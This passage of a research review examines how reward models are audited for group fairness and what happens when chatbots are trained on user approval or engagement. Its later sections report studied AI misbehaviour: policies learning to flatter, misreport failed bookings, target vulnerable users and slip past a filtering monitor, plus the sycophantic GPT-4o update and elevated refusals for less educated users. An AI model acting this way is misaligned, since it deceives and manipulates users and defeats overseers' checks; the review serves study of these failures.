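Elle treated these shares as the model's opinion and measured their distance from a group's answers. On questions whose options form a scale, such as from "agree" to "disagree", the Wasserstein distance measures how much of the total would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, for the shares to match the group's answers. Alignment is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the largest possible distance, averaged over the questions.

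Suppose a question has the options "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", and a reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0. These scores convert to shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a group's answers split 50%, 30% and 20%, the alignment is 0.86. Multiplying the model's scores by 10 would keep the options in the same order, but the share for "agree" would rise to almost 100% and the alignment would fall to 0.65.

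Alignment can therefore differ between models that rank the options identically. In Elle's results, alignment depended much more on the reward model than on the group. On PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the seven models.

The order of the groups was more consistent across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation was 0.67. It was higher for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), and lower for ethnic groups (0.30). The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

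Elle takes this as evidence that reward models consistently favour some groups' opinions, but the measure itself could produce a similar pattern. In the example above, a model that scored all three options equally would still have an alignment of 0.85 with the group. Its alignment would be only 0.55 with a group in which 90% agreed and 10% were neutral. When a model's scores are close together, groups with divided opinions look better represented than groups whose members mostly agree. That may be why people with extreme political views ranked low. Comparing each reward model with one that scores all options equally would show how much of the ranking comes from the groups' own answers.

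Elle's study and Li and colleagues' audit both find differences between groups, but they measure different things and don't identify the same attributes. Li and colleagues found significant differences by ethnicity for all nine of their models, while Elle's models mostly ranked ethnic groups differently from one another. These findings can both be true, because different models may favour different ethnic groups. In both studies, some religious groups did poorly, although one result comes from survey answers and the other from a language model's imitations.

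Elle also tested whether the models reward stereotypes. In one test, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. One of the seven models never chose this answer throughout the test, while another chose it very often. On a different set of sentences, two models usually scored the stereotype highest and several others showed no clear preference. We can therefore learn little about one reward model by auditing another. Reward models that score generated images also show related demographic skews.

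### Telling the reward model who is asking

A developer could try to serve different groups with one reward model by describing the user in the prompt. Elle tested this by adding a short biography, telling the model to answer as a member of the group, or adding a survey question with the user's answer. The descriptions covered 180 groups. If the method worked, alignment with a group should rise when the prompt describes one of its members.

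Adding a description of the user to the prompt rarely made a reward model match the opinions of that user's group better, and in most cases it made the match worse. The paper says that this steering had almost no statistically significant effects, yet it also reports effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, all with p-values below 0.001. Most likely, the descriptions changed the scores detectably but too little to be useful, and often in the wrong direction. With a description in the prompt, two models scored stereotypes highest more often, and another did so less often.

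Elle collected most of the data for this study between July and September 2024, and all seven models were open and small enough for a university to run. Newer reward models may make better use of a description. But a developer who wants to rely on one needs to test it against the choices of people in each group, because a description may change the scores without bringing them closer to what those people want.

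## What does a difference in average score between groups show?

Suppose an auditor uses a reward model to score a chatbot's answers to two groups of users. The answers to group A average 2.5, and those to group B average 2.2. The chatbot may be giving group B worse answers, but the gap could also have other causes:

- Group B asks different questions, and the reward model's scores for those questions run lower.
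- The answers to group B are just as good but contain fewer lists or more hedges.
- The reward model is less accurate for group B, for instance because it gives too little credit to good answers in a dialect that was rare in its training data.

A simple formula separates these causes:

score = zero point of the prompt + a · substance + b · style + random error

The averages alone don't show how much each term contributes to the gap. Random error averages out over many answers, so a reward model that is only noisier for group B doesn't produce a gap. But the model can produce a gap if a, the credit it gives for substance, differs between the groups.

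### Eight academic fields as social groups

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, compared average scores in this way. The usual test for bias changes a word in the prompt, such as "he" to "she", and compares the results. They object that this assumes everyone asks the same questions, when in practice different groups ask about different things. They therefore call a reward model fair if its average score is nearly the same for every group, with each group using its own prompts:

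|average score for group G − average score for group G′| ≤ ε

This definition assumes true quality is equal across groups. Song and colleagues found no public set of user prompts with demographic data, so they used papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the response was the paper's real abstract. They took 2,000 papers from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science, and treated each field as a social group defined by occupation.

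For each of the eight reward models, average scores differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of fields. The researchers conclude that all the models are unfair, and that the best models on RewardBench are also the fairer ones.

The study measures how reward models score academic prose on different subjects. Occupation is a reasonable attribute to study, but economists wrote these abstracts rather than receiving them from a chatbot. The study doesn't include recipes or cover letters, which an economist might ask a chatbot for.

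The researchers argue that the abstracts are high in quality because experts wrote them, so they should get full marks for correctness and coherence. But reward models also respond to completeness and clarity. A mathematician may state a theorem in two sentences, while an economist explains the motivation, the data and the result. The economist's abstract could score higher because it tells a general reader more, even if the mathematician's is just as sound.

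The zero point is a further problem. Because it can vary by prompt, economics and mathematics abstracts needn't be scored from the same level.

Comparing models doesn't settle the question either. Song and colleagues correlated the eight field averages of Nemotron-340B-Reward with those of the other models. Five of the seven correlations were above 0.8. They interpret this as a sign of systematic bias, perhaps from similar training data, but real differences between the abstracts could also produce this agreement. The correlation with one model, Eurus-RM-7b, was −0.74, so fields that scored high with Nemotron tended to score low with Eurus. The scores of at least one of these two models must therefore reflect something other than quality.

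### Dividing by a mean with an arbitrary zero

Reward models use different scales, so Song and colleagues divided the largest gap between two fields by the model's average score. The result stays the same if every score is multiplied by a constant, but it changes if a constant is added, even though adding a constant doesn't affect which response the model prefers. Suppose there are only two fields, with averages of 4 and 6. The gap is 2 and the overall average is 5, so the result is 40%. Adding 5 to every score lowers it to 20%, subtracting 4 raises it to 200%, and subtracting 7 makes it −100%.

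The published F-statistics allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the zero point. An F-statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. With eight fields and 16,000 abstracts, the share of the variance in scores between fields is 7F / (7F + 15,992). The last column gives this share.

| Reward model | RewardBench rank | Largest gap divided by mean | Share of variance between fields |
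|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 1 | 12.49% | 15.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 2 | 9.78% | 3.0% |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 8 | 82.09% | 5.6% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 12 | −111.52% | 9.3% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 16 | 39.53% | 6.4% |
| Tulu-v2.5-13b | 19 | 262.89% | 14.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 22 | 110.63% | 10.6% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 23 | 87.46% | 18.5% |

FsfairX's value is negative only because its average score is below zero. Tulu's is 263% because its average is close to zero compared with the gap. Nemotron has the second-largest share of variance between fields, although it looks like one of the fairest models in the third column. Among the other seven models, those with a better rank tend to have a smaller share, which gives some support to the claim that better models are fairer. But the share also falls when scores vary more within each field, so it is also an imperfect measure of fairness.

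Song's (2025) master's thesis, *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models*, reports that biases in reward models can carry over into a small language model, Phi-1.5, during fine-tuning. Under the usual training objective, a bias can carry over only if it changes the score gaps between responses to the same prompt, and comparing average scores across fields doesn't measure those gaps.

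### Equal answers with a gap, and unequal answers without one

Suppose a reward model adds 0.64, the bonus implied by the Skywork training data, to the score of any answer with a list. Suppose also that the zero point is the same for every prompt, and that group B writes short, casual messages and the chatbot replies to them in casual prose.

| Case | Group | Average substance | Answers with a list | Average score |
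|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal answers | A | 2.00 | 80% | 2.51 |
| Equal answers | B | 2.00 | 30% | 2.19 |
| Unequal answers | A | 2.00 | 30% | 2.19 |
| Unequal answers | B | 1.68 | 80% | 2.19 |

In the first case, the answers are equally good, and formatting alone produces the gap of 0.32. In the second, one in ten answers to group B might contain a serious error that lowers the substance part of the score by 3.2 points, or 0.32 on average across the group. The extra lists raise the average score by the same amount, so the auditor finds no gap.

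An inaccurate reward model can also hide a difference in quality between groups. Suppose group A gets answers in standard English and group B gets answers in its own dialect. The reward model gives correct answers 3 and wrong ones 1 in standard English, but 2.6 and 2.2 in the dialect. If 70% of the answers to group A and 50% of those to group B are correct, both groups average 2.4.

Differences in the style of answers may matter more than noise in users' messages. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 reward models on material from RM-Bench. On the chat questions, changing the style of the responses reduced the models' confidence in their preferences more often, and by more, than adding noise to the prompts did. But some of the most damaging changes also altered the meaning of the response, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style.

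### What educational testing offers

Exam designers face the same problem when one group of pupils gets a question right less often than another. The question may be unfair, or the group may have had worse teaching. Testing specialists call the overall difference "impact". They call it differential item functioning (DIF) when pupils of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) uses the phrase "compare the comparable" for the principle of comparing pupils of equal ability.

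Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discuss a standard way of doing this. Examiners sort pupils by ability, usually measured by total score, and compare the groups at each level. An auditor can adapt the method by giving a reward model pairs of responses and counting how often it scores the correct one higher. The auditor sorts the pairs by difficulty, for instance by how often a panel of people finds the correct response. In this invented example, group B asks more difficult questions:

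| Pairs | Correct choices, group A | Correct choices, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 720 of 800 (90%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Hard | 120 of 200 (60%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| All | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) |

The overall gap is 28 points, but at either level of difficulty it is only 10. Most of the gap comes from the questions, while the 10 points are a sign that the reward model is less accurate for group B. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure combines the levels into one odds ratio:

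α = sum of (R_A · W_B / N) / sum of (W_A · R_B / N)

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong choices for each group at one level, N is the total number of pairs at that level, and the sums run over the levels. A value of 1 means no difference between the groups. Here the ratio is 76.8 / 44.8, or 1.71, and its natural logarithm is 0.54.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, requires a difference to be large as well as statistically significant. According to *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!*, ETS treats values below 0.43 on this logarithmic scale as negligible and reserves its most serious category for values of at least 0.64. The example falls between these two values, in the "slight to moderate" category. A minimum size would also be useful in studies like Song and colleagues', because with 16,000 responses even a tiny difference can be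 statistically significant.

The auditor has to sort answers by a measure that is independent of the reward model. If the auditor used the model's own scores, any bias would also affect the sorting and might disappear from the comparison. Even with a good measure, DIF is necessary but not sufficient for bias, as the tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* points out. For example, a group may agree with a reward model less often because its members want different answers.

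Testing organisations apply similar checks to automated scoring of essays and other written answers. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) includes comparisons of human and machine scores for each subgroup. If people rate the answers to both groups of users equally but the automated scorer gives one group's answers lower scores, the gap is more likely to come from the scorer than from the answers.

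Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a related method on nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. They took each comment's level of hatefulness from human ratings, then estimated how each model's threshold changed with the group that the comment targeted:

log-odds of the next harsher rating = hatefulness of comment − difficulty of question − severity of rater − threshold of rating − adjustment for rater and target group

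Of the 126 adjustments (nine models by 14 target groups), 82 were significant. All nine models labelled comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than expected, and most were less ready than expected to do so for comments about gay people. The scale comes from human ratings, so the adjustments measure how far the models depart from people's judgments, which may themselves be biased. The study also concerns the groups that comments target, not the groups that users belong to. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) calls the systematic use of such methods to study bias in language models "still nascent".

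### Designing a sounder audit

An auditor can start by sending the chatbot pairs of requests that differ only in what identifies the user's group. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's cancels the zero point, provided that the reward model scores both with the same prompt. If one request is in dialect, its wording could shift the zero point, so the auditor should also score both answers with one neutral version of the request.

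Matched requests miss problems with questions that only one group asks, which was Song and colleagues' original objection. The auditor therefore also needs each group's own questions, sorted by topic and difficulty. The auditor can then compare the groups within each topic and average the gaps, using the same topic weights for both groups, so that a difference in topic mix doesn't produce an overall gap.

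Some of the tasks should have checkable answers, so that the auditor can compare the share of correct answers between groups without using a reward model. For tasks such as writing a letter, members of each group should rate the answers. If the groups' ratings are equal but the reward model's scores differ, the reward model is probably causing the difference. If the ratings differ too, the answers may really serve one group worse, though the groups may also use the rating scale differently. Having each person compare two answers avoids part of the problem with rating scales.

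The auditor should also record the length, formatting, tone and hedging of the answers given to each group. Subtracting an estimated effect of style from the gap in average score can also remove real differences in quality. A better test is to rewrite the answers given to group A in the style of those given to group B without changing their content, score them again, and measure how much the gap shrinks.

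Finally, testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. Eight groups give 28 pairs, and 28 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 76% of the time. Song and colleagues used Tukey's test, which corrects for this, so multiple comparisons don't explain their results. An auditor may also want to test combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, which would add more comparisons to correct for.

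In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) provide methods for auditing many groups at once. To certify that a system performs adequately for every group, they calculate error margins that hold for all the groups simultaneously. They resample the data many times, record the largest deviation across groups in each sample, adjusted for group size, and use those maximums to set the margins. To flag groups with poor results, they use a less strict method that limits the expected share of false flags. They applied this second method to COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and examined 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, with the limit set at 10%. In a chatbot audit, the resampling should draw whole users instead of single answers, because answers to the same user are not independent.

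### Audits without reward scores

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used matched requests to audit OpenAI's own models. First-person fairness means fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards someone it evaluates, such as a job applicant. Because ChatGPT could remember users' names, the researchers took the opening messages of real conversations and varied the user's name when generating new answers to them. The names suggested two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The private data included 1.1 million prompts.

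GPT-4o rated the quality of GPT-4o-mini's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or race. They also measured harmful stereotypes, using a net rate to allow for chance:

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

If a chatbot suggests teaching or engineering at random to everyone, it will suggest teaching to the woman and engineering to the man in a quarter of pairs, and the opposite in another quarter, so the net rate is zero. Across random chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model, but it exceeded 2% when an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. In a comparison of four models, the stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning than before it, so this training doesn't always increase bias.

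The audit used an LLM judge, GPT-4o, instead of a reward model. People's ratings of harmful stereotypes correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names. These checks don't show whether GPT-4o would notice a small loss of accuracy. Changing a name also leaves the user's topic and writing style the same, as the researchers acknowledge.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) measured correctness directly, by putting a short biography of the user before 1,817 multiple-choice questions and testing GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with less education and for non-native speakers of English. On science exam questions, GPT-4's drops in accuracy were small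 and not significant, while Claude's were significant for less educated users.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.61% when it was given no biography. Refusals counted against accuracy, so they explain part of Claude's drop in accuracy for these users. The other two models did not refuse them more often. Most of the biographies were invented and somewhat exaggerated, which may have inflated the effects.

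The two audits are compatible, since a first name is a weak sign of who the user is, whereas these biographies described education and language directly. The audits also tested different models and used different measures of quality. Both are now old, and their figures don't describe current systems. OpenAI included a first-person fairness evaluation in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 and again in the one for GPT-5.6.

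Newer chatbots that adapt to their users are harder to audit from outside. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that a model can answer the same prompt differently in a fresh request than in a user's personalised session. An audit that sends matched prompts through an API can therefore miss differences that build up over months of use.

### Real conversations

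No published audit appears to compare reward scores between groups of users in real chat logs. Companies have the conversations but can't easily release them, and public logs contain little information about the users. For example, WildChat contains one million conversations with ChatGPT. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), WildChat also includes location, request headers and disguised IP addresses, but these don't establish a person's education, ethnicity or first language.

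An auditor could still use WildChat to compare countries by selecting questions with checkable answers, matching them by topic, language and difficulty, and comparing how often the chatbot was right. Running the reward model on the same answers would then show whether it scores correct answers above wrong ones equally often for each country. Scoring every answer and averaging by country would repeat the problems of Song and colleagues' study, because people in different countries ask different questions and often write in different languages.

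## What happens when the metric is user approval or engagement?

A chatbot's developer can turn users' actions into training labels, whether they press a button, write back, ask for a different answer, leave or return. Paid raters follow written instructions to compare two answers to somebody else's question, whereas users see one answer to their own question, and most never rate it.

### From a click to a label

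| What the user does | Usual label for the response | Other reasons for doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Presses a thumbs-up or a heart | Good | Politeness, or a friendly goodbye |
| Writes another message | Good | The answer was unclear or incomplete |
| Asks for a new version of the answer | Bad | Curiosity about the alternatives |
| Returns on a later day | Good, for the whole conversation | Habit or loneliness |

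Each response gets a label y of 1 or 0. The reward model outputs p, the probability that the label is 1, and training minimises this loss:

loss = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

A score based on heart presses has a fixed zero point, unlike a score trained on pairs of responses. But average scores still depend partly on what users talked about, because people press the heart more readily when saying thank you than when asking about tax.

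When paid raters judge answers, the policy usually has little information about the individual rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that the policy can then exploit only weaknesses that raters share on average. When users judge the answers, their messages give the policy much more information about them. The answers can also change the users' preferences. A user who has been talked into a risky plan by a chatbot, for example, will probably like answers that support the plan. A policy can therefore raise its score either by improving its answers or by influencing the user who judges them.

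### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai Research runs an app with chatbots designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the behaviour of the app's users in 50 million partial conversations. In one version, they labelled a response as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it, so with K = 1 any reply counts.

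The researchers used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, as the policy and fine-tuned it on novels. The app chose each reply by best-of-n, with n = 4. In A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a product, the researchers compared this chatbot with the same one without a reward model. The gain in conversation length grew by about 11 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data and reached about 50% with 24 million examples.

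A 30-day test with new users compared three labels:

| Event the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points each, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, but the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could be due to chance.

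Chai also measured explicit approval by asking users to rate some responses from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of 2.5 points. Conversation length also depends on more than the text, since delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%.

The study measured only forms of use or approval. Irvine and colleagues argued that these chatbots are meant to entertain, and longer conversations are a reasonable sign that they do. But the study did not measure whether users were better off or later glad of the time they had spent. A lonely person who talks to the app for four hours every night raises both conversation length and retention, whether or not the conversations help.

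Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. They think the training could have contributed, but the published screenshots they cite can't establish that it did.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with Meta's chatbot. Users can put a heart on a message, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and first checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The average score it gave each version's responses to a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with that version's change in hearts in A/B tests.

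Meta had not optimised any of those ten versions for hearts. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model against separate scores for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and tested two weightings of the heart score with real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
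| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. With the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was still writing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A reward for continued conversation, as at Chai, would have the opposite effect, so the damage depends on which behaviour the developer rewards.

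The conspicuous goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. Per 100,000 messages, the 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts, and about 2,100 more messages contained "bye" after training. If these received hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for only about two of the 28. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone the researchers noticed. Length hardly changed, because the researchers had made sure beforehand that the heart score depended little on it.

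Han and colleagues say they increased hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. That score comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices, so some of the fall may reflect a difference in taste between annotators and users. But the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, so it would have done little to prevent a decline in accuracy.

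### Training on users who can be influenced

Williams and colleagues studied what a policy might learn if some users rewarded harmful answers. They used simulated users because experimenting on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In most settings, the same model also played the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the policy on these with KTO, a method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and then repeated the process with new conversations.

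| Setting | Situation | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants approval for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
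| Politics | The question reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had rarely shown most of them. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was thinking of selling the pharmacy's medication to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding detection. Training also made Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behave more harmfully.

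At first, all the simulated users rewarded such answers. This is especially unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an honest reply, so the researchers repeated that experiment with mixed populations. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave the other 98% appropriate answers.

Even so small a group can matter if the policy can tell its members apart from other users. Suppose a harmful answer gains g points with a vulnerable user and loses l points with anyone else. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the policy can't identify them, the harmful answer raises the average score only when 0.02g exceeds 0.98l, so g must be more than 49 times l. But if some cue appears in the messages of 90% of vulnerable users and 1% of the others, about 65% of the users who show it are vulnerable. Among users who show the cue, a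 harmful answer raises the average score when g is more than about half of l.

In the experiment, the cue was a description of the user's character, for example as gullible, but an arbitrary cue also worked. In one variation, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the policy learned to target users who liked red. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the policy had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

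### What did the safeguards do?

The researchers first mixed standard safety data into the training, but this did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the policy's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could have thought the problem was solved. Even without the safety data, the tests did not detect the harmful behaviour when 2% of users were vulnerable, as the trained policy scored the same as the original model.

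They also had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was consistently best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect because a real assistant might sensibly ask the same question.

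In the therapy and politics settings, the judge was good at recognising harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed the filter.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as in the user's interest. The researchers acknowledge that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but a reviewer who trusted it could easily miss the problem.

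### The limits of simulated users

The researchers wrote the vulnerability into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't estimate how many real users would reward harmful answers, or how strongly. Some settings also made harmful behavior unusually rewarding. The booking tool always failed, and users who tried the harmful activity had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The same small model usually served as both policy and user, so the policy may also have exploited quirks in how that model gives ratings.

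The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on up to ten turns proved too unstable to make the policy much more harmful, so slow manipulation over weeks remains untested. Williams and colleagues cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as support, but the replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll has since weakened that evidence. Williams and colleagues' own result supports the claim that if some users reward harmful answers and the conversation reveals which users they are, this kind of training can produce a model that identifies and exploits them.

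### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

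The update combined several changes, including a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a different use of memory, and fresher data. Before the release, results on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

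The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both measured much the same thing. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training makes a chatbot better at winning approval, the chatbot will usually appear to have improved in a test that measures approval.

OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause sycophancy by weakening the main reward signal, which had held it in check. This is arithmetically plausible. For example, the main signal might score an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.6. Adding either new signal alone would leave the honest answer ahead by 0.4, but adding both would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

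Neither of OpenAI's posts reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so the signal's contribution is an inference. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. The posts are better evidence for the test results and the decision to release, which the company could observe directly and had little reason to invent.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and hallucination as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. According to OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update had relied too much on short-term feedback, and future training would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

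### When the user's preference moves

Long-term satisfaction is a safer target if people's preferences stay the same. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a simple recommender system whose users gradually come to prefer whatever they have already seen. Each item is a number x, and after t items the user's stated preference is:

stated preference = (α · θ + x₁ + x₂ + … + x_t) / (α + t)

Here θ is the original preference, and a larger α means the user holds to it more firmly. If a user with θ = 0.2 sees ten items at 0, the stated preference falls to 0.17 with α = 50 and to 0.07 with α = 5.

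After each item, the user says whether the next one should be higher or lower, and the recommender moves it by ω/t in that direction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 values of ω and scored each over 100 rounds, once with α = 50, the developer's mistaken belief about users, and once with α = 5, the true value. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8. But the ω that scored highest with α = 50 scored 986 with α = 5, compared with 56,539 for the best available ω.

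These figures warrant caution because the text defines satisfaction by closeness to the original preference, while the printed formula uses the stated preference. Under that formula, a recommender that always showed 0 would score about 367,000 with the true α, far above the published maximum, so the simulation probably used something different. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example is not compelling evidence about real systems.

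The drift doesn't depend on those scores. After 100 items at 0, a user with α = 5 reports a preference of about 0.01. That user would then report being satisfied in a survey, although the recommender never showed anything close to what they originally wanted. Asking people later therefore doesn't fully solve the problem of relying on their first reaction.

The same concern applies to social media, where platforms have long optimised for clicks and watch time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite arguments that this promotes misinformation, polarisation and anger, but their simulation doesn't test those claims.

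### What flattering advice does to people

Experiments have found that even one conversation can shift a person's judgment. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often chatbots side with the user. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The verdict on every post was that the writer was in the wrong. On average, 11 language models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

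In one experiment, 804 people read a scenario of this kind with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic response, and answered as if they were the person involved. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse the participant's actions about as often as commercial models do or not to endorse them. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version on ratings from 1 to 7.

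| Rating | Written scenario | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| The response was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who collected ratings and return visits would see only advantages in it, because neither measure shows whether the user apologised to a friend. The effects barely changed after the researchers adjusted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they were not confined to an obviously vulnerable group.

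The live experiment doesn't establish that the sycophantic chatbot made people's judgments worse, because nobody independently decided who was right in those conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiment also compared two chatbots, so part of the gap may come from the other version making people doubt themselves. It measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not what they later did.

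They did find a possible mechanism. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to discuss that person's point of view. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They again found that sycophantic AI reduced people's willingness to repair their relationships.

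### What user behaviour can reveal

Users know things that a paid rater can't, such as which file they meant or whether the code ran on their computer. Han and colleagues also argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of ordinary users. Behavioural data cost little and come from real conversations, including kinds that nobody thought to put in a test set.

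A message such as "I asked for the vegetarian version" shows what went wrong, which a thumbs-down doesn't. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, presented in 2026, describes a method that uses such messages to rewrite unsatisfactory answers. Another method in the paper gives the reward model a description of the user based on their past conversations. This could serve people with unusual needs better than one shared score, but it also supplies the kind of information that Williams and colleagues' policy used to single out vulnerable users.

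Negative feedback may be more useful than positive feedback. At Chai, predicting which answers users would replace improved retention more than predicting which would keep them talking. Reward models trained to avoid low star ratings also lengthened conversations more than the one trained to predict four stars. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also mark down some correct answers. Han and colleagues' heart model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and Williams and colleagues' simulated users tended to mark the chatbot down for admitting that a booking had failed. Someone therefore has to read the complaints before treating them as evidence of errors.

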